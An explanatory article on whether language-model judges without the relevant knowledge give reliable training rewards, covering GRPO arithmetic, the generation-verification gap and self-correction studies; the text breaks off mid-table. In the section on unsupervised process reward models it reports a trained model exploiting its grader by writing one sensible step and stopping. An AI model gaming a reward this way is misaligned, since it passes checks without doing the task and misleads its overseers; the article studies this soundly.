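# Can a language model's grades be trusted as a training reward when it does not know the subject?

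## How a language model's grade becomes a training signal

A judge is a language model that grades another language model's output. A developer gives it a prompt containing a question, an answer and an instruction such as "is the final answer correct?", and the judge returns a verdict. Developers use these verdicts both to compare finished models and to train models. In training, a program turns each verdict into a number, the reward. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights of the model that wrote the answer so that answers with a high reward become more likely. This model is the trained model, which researchers also call the policy or the student.

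A language model grades an answer whether or not it has the knowledge the question requires, and the training program uses the grade the same way in both cases.

A simple program can grade some tasks by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with a stored one, or by running code against tests. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) lists proofs, partial credit and open-ended answers as cases with no exact checker. People can grade such work, but this is slow and expensive because training needs grades for many thousands of answers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early comparison of human and machine feedback, showed that developers could prompt a language model for rewards directly during training. Machine feedback worked about as well as human feedback on three text-writing tasks. It helped even when the grader was an exact copy of the trained model from before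 training.

The practice has since reached large production models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using rules and test cases to grade answers on tasks that are easy to verify. On other tasks, the model being trained grades its own answers against written criteria, and the same training also improves its grading. According to the report, this means DeepSeek needs only a small set of human annotations.

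### From verdict to number

The simplest method is to accept or reject each answer. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Their judges return a probability that the answer is correct, and a threshold converts it into a reward of 1 or 0. "I don't know" receives 0.5, so guessing gives a higher average reward only when the model is right more than half the time. At the default threshold of 0.5, one judge accepted 70 to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, so Yue and Vance also ran stricter versions that accepted only 50% or 35%.

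Agnihotri and Kapoor use the probability itself as the reward instead of applying a threshold. They first correct the judge's raw probabilities, which tend to be overconfident, using about a thousand labelled answers. After the correction, about 80% of answers that score 0.8 should be right.

Longer answers usually need a rubric, a written list of criteria that the judge applies one by one. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge writes a short text on each criterion, a program extracts a yes or a no from it, and the weighted results make up the reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, has the judge score each criterion from 0 to 4, rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, and takes a weighted average. A report with full marks on a criterion of weight 3 and half marks on a criterion of weight 1 would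 earn 0.875.

All of these rewards are given for the answer as a whole. If only the final answer counts, a solution that reaches the right result through faulty reasoning gets the same reward as a sound one. A process reward model grades each step of the reasoning instead. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this as a difference in density, because an outcome reward comes only once, at the end of the answer, and does not show which part earned it, while step rewards come at the end of every step.

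Agnihotri and Kapoor get both kinds of grade from one judge by changing the question. They ask "is the final answer correct?" to grade the outcome and "which step is the first error?" to grade the steps. The judge answers the second question by spreading its probability over the steps, and the reward for a failed attempt grows with the share of steps before the first error. Agnihotri and Kapoor give that share a weight of one half, so if the judge puts all its probability on step seven of a ten-step solution, six of the ten steps count as progress and the failed attempt earns 0.3.

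### What ties a verdict to the truth

Judges also differ in what they receive. A reference-free judge gets only the question and the answer, while a reference-based judge also gets a reference answer to treat as correct. The two prompts can be nearly identical. For example, the reference-based template in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) is the reference-free one with a reference answer added. But this addition changes the task greatly, because comparing two answers takes much less knowledge than deciding whether one answer is true.

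Developers often use rule-based rewards and model graders together. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on models from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists rule-based rewards, a 72-billion-parameter model that scores answers against a reference, and a reward model trained on human preferences that needs no reference. A model grader is useful even when a reference exists, because a program that compares strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

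A verdict's grounding is its link to the information that settles whether an answer is correct. That information can be in the judge's weights, in its prompt, or in the result of a check that the judge runs. For example, if the trained model answers "Hue" to the question "What was the capital of South Vietnam?", the information that settles correctness is that the capital was Saigon.

- **Weights.** The judge recalls from its training that the capital was Saigon, and rejects the answer. Researchers call this kind of recall parametric knowledge.
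- **Prompt.** The developer has put the reference answer "Saigon", or an encyclopedia passage on South Vietnam, in front of the judge, which compares and rejects.
- **A check.** The judge searches for the country's name, reads the page it finds, and rejects.

A judge with none of these still returns a verdict. It may respond to the answer's confident tone or to a vague association between Hue and the word "capital" (Hue was the seat of Vietnam's emperors until 1945). Such a verdict may happen to be correct, but it isn't based on the fact.

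Judges check work in other ways when the task isn't to look something up. In *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work, the judge can run code to verify a financial calculation, though it is used for evaluation and not for training. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of models that operate computer interfaces, describes judges that probe the live system for evidence that the model did its task. Older judges only read a log of the model's actions.

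### Measuring a judge's errors

A judge can fail by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one, and a single accuracy figure mixes the two. If seven of eight answers are wrong, a judge that rejects everything is correct 87.5% of the time and useless as a reward. Two rates avoid the problem. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The difference between them is the judge's discrimination:

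discrimination = TPR − FPR

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses this quantity under its statistical name, Youden's index. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that scores 0 accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about correctness. The judge that rejects everything scores 0, as does one that accepts everything. A judge that scores below 0 accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

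Judges with similar discrimination (the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted) can err in opposite directions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics test and rejected 16.2% of right ones, a discrimination of about 0.50. It also cites a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, a discrimination of about 0.59, though on a different test set. In training, the first grader would reward many wrong answers, while the second would leave many right ones unrewarded. Raising a judge's threshold shifts its errors from the first kind towards the second, because it accepts fewer answers, both right and wrong. Its discrimination may rise or fall as a result.

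### One step of training

Most of the experiments on judges as rewards use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The usual method before it, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to estimate the expected reward on a question, then compares each answer's reward with that estimate. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the estimate, so it doesn't need the second model. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, while Agnihotri and Kapoor sample eight.

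The grader scores every answer in the group, and GRPO converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely, and a larger advantage in either direction causes a larger change. When the grade covers the whole answer, every token (a word or part of a word) gets the same advantage. Another term in the algorithm keeps the trained model from drifting too far from its starting point.

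Suppose we sample eight answers to the earlier question about South Vietnam. Two say Saigon, three say Hue and three say Da Nang. The judge has no reference answer and does not firmly recall the fact. It accepts Saigon, and also Hue because of that vague association, but rejects Da Nang. Its TPR is 1, its FPR is 0.5 and its discrimination is 0.5, about the same as the language model's on the mathematics test above.

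Five rewards of 1 and three of 0 give a group mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.48. Each accepted answer therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.625) / 0.48, or about +0.77, and each rejected answer gets about −1.29. The last column of the table shows what a grader with the answer key would have produced from the same eight answers.

| Answers | Judge's reward | Advantage from the judge | Advantage from the answer key |
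|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × Saigon (right) | 1 | +0.77 | +1.73 |
| 3 × Hue (wrong) | 1 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 3 × Da Nang (wrong) | 0 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

GRPO reinforces each "Hue" and each "Saigon" equally. Because "Hue" appears more often, 60% of the reinforcement in this step goes to a false answer. The right answers also get less than half the advantage they would have received with the answer key.

The step still has some value, because the right answers have an average advantage of about +0.77 and the wrong ones about −0.26, a gap of 1.03. Rad and colleagues show that this gap always equals the discrimination divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.5 / 0.48, so right answers do better on average than wrong ones whenever discrimination is above zero.

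This judge makes the same mistake every time, so the average is less reassuring than it would be if the mistakes were random, affecting Hue in one step and Da Nang in the next. Repeated steps would remove Da Nang, and every answer in the group would then earn a reward of 1. When all the rewards in a group are equal, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing more from the question, as Gupta and Joshi point out. Hue would still be among the model's answers, and further training on the question would not remove it.

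The problem is worse on questions that the trained model cannot answer at all. If all eight answers are wrong, an answer key gives eight zeros and the model does not change. If a judge mistakenly accepts one of them, the mean is 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.33, and that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, more than three times as large as in the example above. Part of this comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which inflates advantages in groups whose rewards vary little, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. Some versions of GRPO, including the one Agnihotri and Kapoor use, omit this division. The wrong answer would then get +0.875, still the largest advantage in its group.

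Including "Saigon" in the prompt would have prevented all of these errors. But developers use reference-free judges where they have no answer to include, and the judge often has no obvious knowledge advantage over the model it grades. In DeepSeek-V4, the two are the same model. There is also evidence that judges grade worse on questions they cannot answer. Without a reference answer, a judge might get its knowledge of correctness from the response it is grading, if errors are easier to spot than to avoid. Otherwise, that knowledge might have to be in the judge already or come from outside. Or training might draw mostly on what the trained model can already do, and need little knowledge from the judge.

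## The view that judging is easier than answering

On one view, a judge can grade answers that it could not have produced, because checking an answer takes less ability than finding one. Its grades could then improve the trained model even when the judge has no answer key and is no better at the task than that model. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. Training on machine-made grades developed from the assumption that models are usually better at checking.

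### The origins of training on AI feedback

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback as a way to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. A model compared two model-written answers to a provocative request and chose the better one according to a written principle drawn from a list of about ten. The researchers trained another model to predict these choices and used its score as the reward.

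Bai and colleagues first tested whether models could pick the better of two answers. The test had 438 pairs of answers, ranked in advance for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. About half of the pairs were new and harder, because models already chose correctly well over 90% of the time on the older ones. Larger models chose better, and writing out their reasoning before choosing helped them further. From the trend, Bai and colleagues expected models above 52 billion parameters to match graders trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons. But they said that, for AI supervision in general, the supervisor's capability must keep pace with that of the model it supervises.

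*RLAIF vs. RLHF* tested how much a stronger grader helps. When a much larger model graded summaries of Reddit posts, human raters preferred the trained model's summaries to those of its starting point 71% of the time. With a grader the same size as the trained model, the figure was 68%. On helpful dialogue, with a copy of the starting model as the grader, it was 66%. A larger grader therefore added little on these tasks.

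In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) went further and let the grader change during training. Their model, based on Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each out of five. Training then made the best answer more likely relative to the worst, and the resulting model wrote and graded the next batch. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% in its first version to 20.4% in its third. Its agreement with human rankings also rose, from 78.7% of pairs to 81.7%. The answers more than doubled in length, which may explain part of the higher win rate.

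The gains were uneven, with little improvement in mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their method mainly helps a model make better use of the knowledge it already has. There is no sign that self-grading added factual knowledge. The score on Natural Questions, a test of such knowledge, fell from 35.5 to 31.9 between the first version of the model and the third. Yuan and colleagues attribute such drops to training prompts that had little to do with the test, so the fall is poor evidence that self-grading damages factual knowledge.

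### Three kinds of gap

Most of this early work concerned style, helpfulness and harm. Whether a proof or a date is also easier to check than to produce depends on where the advantage comes from. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes computational, factual and aesthetic gaps.

A computational gap exists when a solution is hard to find but quick to check. For example, a Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Finding one may mean trying an enormous number of routes, while checking a proposed route only means following it and ticking off the points. Computer scientists widely believe that no fast general method for finding these cycles exists, but this is unproven, and a proof would settle the P versus NP question. Beyond the question and the answer, a judge checking such a solution only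 needs to know the rules and apply them correctly.

Judging a factual answer is easier than producing one in the same way that recognising a name in a list is easier than recalling it. When a model answers "What was the capital of South Vietnam?", it has to pick the right word from its whole vocabulary, and a longer answer requires several right choices in a row. When it answers "Was it Saigon?", it chooses between yes and no, and a fairly weak association between Saigon and South Vietnam may be enough. But the model must still have some trace of the fact in its weights, because it can't work out the fact by reading the question more carefully.

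The gap between judging and answering can be aesthetic, as when people recognise great prose but cannot write it. Similarly, models can prefer a stronger model's answers to their own without being able to match them. Nobody can objectively measure whether such a preference is right, and Davidson and colleagues suppose that it draws on training data too diffuse to trace. The early successes with summaries and dialogue were mostly of this kind, so they are weak evidence of how well a judge knows the facts.

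### Learning, keeping and changing invented facts

Gaps in a model's knowledge are hard to study with real facts because nobody knows how often a given fact appeared in the model's training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six subjects, including medicine, politics and religion. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten paraphrases of each fact and trained models only on these sentences. They used two models from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion.

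The tests used questions that never appeared in training. The researchers measured answering by asking for the cure, and checking by asking whether a proposed cure was correct. They averaged the checking accuracy on right and wrong proposals, so a model that agreed with everything would score 50%. They also asked each checking question in reverse ("is this incorrect?") to offset any tendency to say yes.

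In this experiment, the models consistently learned to check a fact before they learned to state it, and for a time they could verify facts that they almost never produced. This gap usually closed with more training, although the smallest Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The training loss, which developers normally watch to follow progress, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

The researchers next trained the same models on about a thousand unrelated sentences of facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed quickly. Their ability to check those facts declined more slowly and levelled off well above it, especially in the larger models and in those that had trained on the invented facts for longer. A model may therefore still recognise a fact it can no longer recall, which helps the case for using it as a grader.

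Finally, the researchers changed the answer in every training sentence and trained the models on the new version. The models then gave only the new cure when asked for one, but accepted both the old and the new when asked to check an answer. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. It arose because the new sentences never stated that the old fact was false, and real news about a change seldom does either.

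This last result is a serious problem for a judge. Suppose half of the trained model's answers name the old cure and half name the new one. The judge accepts them all, so its discrimination is zero and GRPO gives the model no training signal. The same judge would still pass a simple test of its knowledge, because it gives the current answer when asked directly.

### How much data a model needs before it can check

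Davidson and colleagues explain these results by two thresholds. A model needs a certain exposure to a fact before it can check it, and more exposure before it can state it. This produces three regimes:

1. With too little data, the model can neither state the fact nor check it.
2. With more data, it can check the fact but not reliably state it.
3. With plenty of data, it can do both, and the gap closes.

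The researchers tested whether large commercial models behave the same way, using records from 2002 to 2024 that differ in how much people write about them: closing prices of the S&P 500 stock index, NBA basketball scores, and winning numbers of the Mega Millions lottery. Older events tended to fall in the first two regimes and recent ones in the third. The models reached the third regime earlier for subjects that were more widely covered, and did not fully reach it in any year for lottery numbers.

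The second regime can give a judge a large advantage. GPT-5.4 gave the right score for NBA games from around 2013 only half the time. But when asked to judge proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and only 12% of the wrong ones, a discrimination of 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68. That is higher than the figure for either of the mathematics graders that Gupta and Joshi cite. This is probably the best evidence from factual questions for the view that judging is easier.

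But the figure depends on which wrong answers the model has to reject. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject than "London" as the capital of France. They tested the effect with the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly American song chart, by asking models whether a song had held a given rank in a given week. Models rejected a random wrong song from the top ten more often than one that had held that rank a week earlier or later. The difference faded as the distance grew to five weeks. A trained model's mistakes are probably more like these near misses than random errors, so a judge may do worse in training than on a test with arbitrary wrong answers.

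The experiments have other limits. The invented facts were simple statements that required no reasoning to combine, and the models learned them from short, clear sentences after their main training. Davidson and colleagues also did not use the verdicts as rewards.

### Checking steps of mathematics

A judge has more evidence to use in mathematics, because much of what counts for or against a step is in the written solution. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians then spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, rested on an earlier mistake or lacked a proper justification, and by this standard 58% of the steps were right.

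Each of the three models also graded its own solutions. On nearly every problem, all three graded a larger share of the steps correctly than they had got right. Pandit and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging, because it suggests that a judge can find errors reliably without being as strong as the best problem-solvers.

A model needs little skill to score higher as a judge than as a solver, though. If it got 58% of its steps right and then accepted every step, it would also grade 58% of them correctly. To do better, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones.

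The study tested 29 judges. GPT-5's scores correspond to a discrimination of 0.73 on single steps, and Llama-3.3-70B's to only 0.09. The weaker judges marked nearly every step as correct. Judging by its published scores, Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98% of the right steps and 90% of the wrong ones. The ranking of the judges also roughly matched their ability to solve such problems, which led Pandit and colleagues to suggest that checking may require some solving ability.

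More reasoning helped the judges. On a score from 0 to 100 that penalises an imbalance between the two kinds of error, the open model gpt-oss-120B rose from 61 at its lowest reasoning setting to 75 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over many short attempts by a smaller model in the same series did not help, perhaps because each attempt still involved little reasoning. On factual questions, Davidson and colleagues found that extra reasoning made no meaningful difference to either answering or overall checking accuracy. Working through a proof for longer can reveal a gap in it, but more reasoning cannot supply a fact the judge does not know, such as a basketball score.

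### A proof that checking does not require answering

A grader might seem to need the ability to produce right answers, particularly if its grade is itself based on how likely it is to write the answer. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that this is not so. They studied a grader that compares the probability a model gives to an answer after training with the probability it gave before:

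reward = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training)

Here β is a fixed positive number. Because the reward depends on the ratio, an answer can score well while remaining very improbable. Suppose training raises a right answer's probability from one in a billion to three in a billion and hardly changes the probabilities of the wrong answers. The right answer then gets a clearly higher reward, but the model will practically never write it.

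A grader is a verifier with margin δ if it always scores right answers at least δ higher than wrong ones. Razin and colleagues show that training can produce such a verifier while multiplying the total probability of right answers by no more than e^(δ/β), a constant that does not depend on the question. A model that had almost no chance of producing a right answer before training can therefore become a perfect grader and still almost never answer correctly.

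The theorem shows that such a grader is possible, but not whether ordinary training would find it. To test this, the researchers trained a billion-parameter model on pairs of routes through a network, where one route in each pair was a Hamiltonian cycle. On new networks, the model scored the true cycle higher 99.3% of the time. When they asked it to produce cycles, it never produced a correct one, even for the networks it had trained on.

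This is good evidence that grading and answering are separate abilities, but it doesn't show that a judge can do without information about what is right. The grader was trained on pairs in which the better route was already marked, and each question contained the whole network, so no outside facts were needed. The grader was also trained for one task, whereas developers often just prompt a general model.

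### Getting better grades out of the same model

If a model can recognise more errors than it reports when asked, a better method of questioning should improve its grades without outside help. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, built step graders on this idea, using neither human labels for the steps nor the correct final answers.

Their method places a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and reads off the probability that a language model gives to each sign. To score the claim that the first error is in step two, it multiplies the probability of a plus after step one by the probability of a minus after step two. Suppose that the model gives the plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 after the three steps of a solution. The possible verdicts then score as follows:

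| Verdict | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First error in step 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| First error in step 2 | 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.54 |
| First error in step 3 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.07 |
| No error | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.29 |

This is already a form of judging when used on one solution at a time, and it served as the baseline. The new method puts about 13 solutions in a row, so that the model scores each one with the earlier solutions and their proposed signs in its context. Gadetsky and colleagues then trained a grader, built on the same model, to propose the error positions that got the highest joint score. They had to add a penalty for giving every solution the same verdict, because that could also make the score very high.

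The trained grader found the first error more often than the baseline on all four sets of mathematics problems tested. The largest gain was on flawed solutions to Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, where it found 34% of first errors and the baseline found 19%. The gain came from the model's own probabilities, so the model evidently contained information about errors that the baseline did not use. The grader still missed about two thirds of the first errors in that set.

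The step grades also worked as a reward for a mathematics model of 1.5 billion parameters, which scored about 4 points higher on average across three tests than when it trained on a check of the final answer. But a general model of 7 billion parameters learned to exploit the grader after about 100 rounds of training by writing one sensible step and stopping. With a grader trained on human step labels, the same model broke down after about 30 rounds and produced empty or nearly empty answers.

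Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a base model capable enough to make meaningful judgments. Scoring solutions together can bring out what the model knows about mathematical errors, but it cannot add facts the model never learned.

### Where the advantage runs out

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains from grading its own answers. The model writes 128 answers to each question and grades them, and the researchers keep those with high grades:

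gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers

In the earlier example about South Vietnam, two of the eight answers were right, and the judge accepted five, including both right ones. Accuracy is 25% across all eight answers and 40% among the accepted ones, a gap of 15 points. A judge that could not tell right answers from wrong ones would leave accuracy at 25%.

On Natural Questions, the gap almost disappeared. Qwen-2 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters answered correctly 14%, 29% and 41% of the time, and filtering their answers by their own grades changed these figures by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues had expected this because, in their view, a model either learned the relevant fact in training or did not, and asking it to check adds little.

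Davidson and colleagues dispute that reading, arguing that the models had already seen these facts often enough for the gap to close, as it does in their third regime. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models got most of the questions wrong. It could still hold if nearly every fact was either well known to the models or completely unknown.

The source of the wrong answers may also matter. In the invented-facts study, the researchers supplied them. Song and colleagues had each model grade its own answers, and a model that writes "Hue" because it associates Hue with the word "capital" may accept "Hue" for the same reason. This risk also applies when a model grades its own answers during training, as DeepSeek-V4 does on some tasks.

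Even when checking an answer takes less computation than producing one, only a model that can do the checking benefits. Song and colleagues gave models four-by-four sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution takes a few simple comparisons. The Qwen-2 model with 72 billion parameters solved 9% of the puzzles, and filtering by its own grades added 17 points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. In grade-school mathematics, larger models did benefit, but the gain from filtering fell close to zero after two or three rounds of grading and training. Song and colleagues note that no new information enters such a loop, and they suspect that the models lose rare right answers they fail to recognise.

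Even on the view that judging is easier, then, a judge must know either the fact itself or how to check the work. A judge that knows neither gives no warning of this. On the less widely covered records, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 almost never knew the answer and sensibly refused most requests to state it. It refused less often when Davidson and colleagues asked it to check an answer instead.

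## The view that a judge cannot grade what it does not know

An examiner who cannot answer a question and has no answer key can still mark answers for being clear, confident and on topic, but she cannot tell whether they are right. Researchers who distrust reference-free judges argue that a language model without the relevant knowledge is in the same position. Its grades then depend on how an answer looks, so training on them rewards answers that look right, whether or not they are.

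### The premises of the argument

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turn this argument into a mathematical model. They assume that a judge without an answer key works out its own answer to the question, and accepts the answer it is grading if the two match. In ordinary words, the argument needs three premises:

1. The judge has no standard of correctness except its own answer. It has no reference, source or rubric, and no cheap test such as checking the units in a physics problem.
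2. The judge is no better at recognising a right answer than at producing one.
3. When the judge's own answer is wrong, it matches the trained model's wrong answer only by chance.

The developer decides whether the judge gets a reference answer, but the rest of the argument is empirical. Its first premise is false for a sudoku or a Hamiltonian cycle, because a judge can check the answer using only the rules. Chen and colleagues therefore limit their model to questions that have a single right answer and can't be checked this way.

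Let c be the share of questions that the judge answers correctly, and k the number of possible answers. The judge accepts a right answer whenever its own answer is right, so its TPR is c. It accepts a wrong answer only if its own answer is also wrong and happens to be the same one out of the k − 1 wrong answers. This gives

discrimination = c − (1 − c) / (k − 1)

If a judge can answer 40% of a set of four-option questions and accepts only answers that match its own, it accepts 40% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Its discrimination, the difference between those rates, is 0.2. If it can answer only 25%, the rate expected from guessing, it accepts 25% of both right and wrong answers, and its discrimination is zero. On open-ended questions, two independent mistakes almost never match, so discrimination is close to c, the share of questions the judge can answer.

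The third premise favors the judge, because models trained on similar text often make the same mistakes, and the judge accepts the wrong answers it shares. If the judge in the example shared half of the trained model's wrong answers, it would accept 50% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones, and GRPO would on average push the trained model toward wrong answers. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the formula as an upper limit. A judge must answer better than chance to give useful grades, but doing so does not guarantee them.

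The second premise is the most open to dispute. When Davidson and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on basketball scores that it could state only half the time, its discrimination was 0.68, well above the formula's limit of about 0.5. Chen and colleagues allow for such cases by separating how well a judge answers on its own from how well it answers when shown a proposed answer, which may help it remember. But this makes the argument weaker, because the claim is now only that a judge cannot grade what it cannot recognise. It also makes the argument harder to test, because the main way to find out what a judge recognises is to have it grade.

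### Models that review their own reasoning

The argument became prominent through research on self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer and tries to improve it. Several papers had reported large gains. Huang, Chen and colleagues (*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, 2023) pointed out that two of these papers had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The review ended as soon as the model's answer was right, so the model could never replace a right answer with a wrong one.

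Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without this help. The model answered a question, wrote a review of its answer, and then used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. The tests were grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA), and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA), which the models had to answer from memory. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

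| Model and test | First answer | After review, stopping when right | After two reviews without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Without help, every score fell. Llama 2 70B did worse, dropping from 62% to 36.5% on GSM8K. Rewording the review instruction did not turn the losses into gains. Having several copies of a model debate the answer helped, but less than a majority vote over the same number of answers (83.0% against 88.2% with nine answers).

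Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. But poor judgment can't be the only reason why scores fell. A model that knew nothing would have lost no points by keeping every answer, but GPT-3.5 lost about half its right answers on CommonSenseQA in the first round. The request for a review probably led it to switch to another plausible option, as Huang and colleagues also suggest. The experiment therefore measures both how well a model grades and how easily it changes its mind.

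Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured the grading separately. They used puzzles that a simple program can check:

- **Game of 24:** combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.
- **Graph colouring:** colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match.
- **Blocksworld:** plan a series of moves that stacks blocks in a given order.
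- **Mystery Blocksworld:** solve the same kind of planning problem with the names disguised, so that an action might be called "succumb" and require "pain".

GPT-4 proposed a solution to each of 100 puzzles per task and then checked it. If it rejected the solution, it tried again with access to its own criticism, for up to 15 rounds. In a second version, a program checked the solutions and told GPT-4 only whether each was right. Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4's verdicts on larger sets of solutions, and the last column is calculated from the error rates they found.

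| Task | Solved at first attempt | Solved with GPT-4 checking | Solved with a program checking | GPT-4's discrimination as a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 0.69 |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | −0.02 |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 0.02 |

Blocksworld was the only task on which GPT-4 did better when it checked its own answers. On Mystery Blocksworld, almost 80% of its verdicts were correct, but only because most of the plans were wrong and it rejected nearly all of them. It accepted 3 of the 103 correct plans.

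More detailed criticism from the program made little consistent difference. Asking the same question again until the program accepted an answer worked about as well, so the gain came mostly from many attempts and a reliable check.

These puzzles should have favored the view that judging is easier, because they contain all the necessary information and are quick to check. Stechly and colleagues argue that the ease of a check doesn't matter if a model mostly retrieves text resembling its training data instead of carrying out the check. The gap between the two versions of Blocksworld fits this explanation, because disguising the names leaves the logic unchanged. But GPT-4 had all the facts it needed for these tasks. The results show that a judge can be unable to follow a procedure it has been given, which is a different weakness from not knowing a fact such as the capital of South Vietnam.

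Later models have also partly overcome this weakness. Developers now train models to reason at length before answering, which the models in these two studies did not do. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared small Qwen 3 models, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with and without such reasoning. The reasoning models graded more accurately, even when the other models' prompts included examples or rubrics. The 2023 and 2024 results are therefore a poor guide to how well a current model checks a puzzle. They may be a better guide to how well it checks facts, since Davidson and colleagues found that extra reasoning made no meaningful difference on factual questions.

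### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) used human-graded answers to compare the questions a judge could answer with those it could not. Neither self-correction study made this comparison.

The study used 200 questions. Financial professionals wrote 160 of them for a new test, along with reference answers, and each question and answer took about an hour to write and check. One question is how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts for 2023. The lease starts in April 2023, and the company pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 on each of two later dates. Accounting rules let the company spread the $21,000 total evenly over the lease, so the cost for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875. A judge that does not know the rule might accept a tidy answer that records only the $3,000 paid.

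The other 40 questions came from the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, a widely used test of chat models. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers that MT-Bench supplies for them. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 answers were wrong or reached the right result through invalid reasoning, and rewrote them.

Six models, from the small Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, answered every question, producing 1,200 answers. Three people graded each answer, and the researchers left out the 14% on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges. Because people had graded these models' own answers, the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer.

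Each judge graded answers under three conditions: with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. In single grading, it decided whether one answer was correct. In pairwise grading, it chose between a right answer and a wrong one. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and counted a tie if its choice changed.

They measured agreement with people by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

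kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge and the human graders each accept half of the answers, they will agree on 50% by chance. Agreement on 75% then gives a kappa of 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5. In single grading, kappa is zero exactly when discrimination is zero. The table uses figures from the paper's 2026 revision, which differ somewhat from those in the first version.

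| Judge and type of grading | Questions it could answer, no reference | Questions it could not answer, no reference | Questions it could not answer, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, single | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4, single | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
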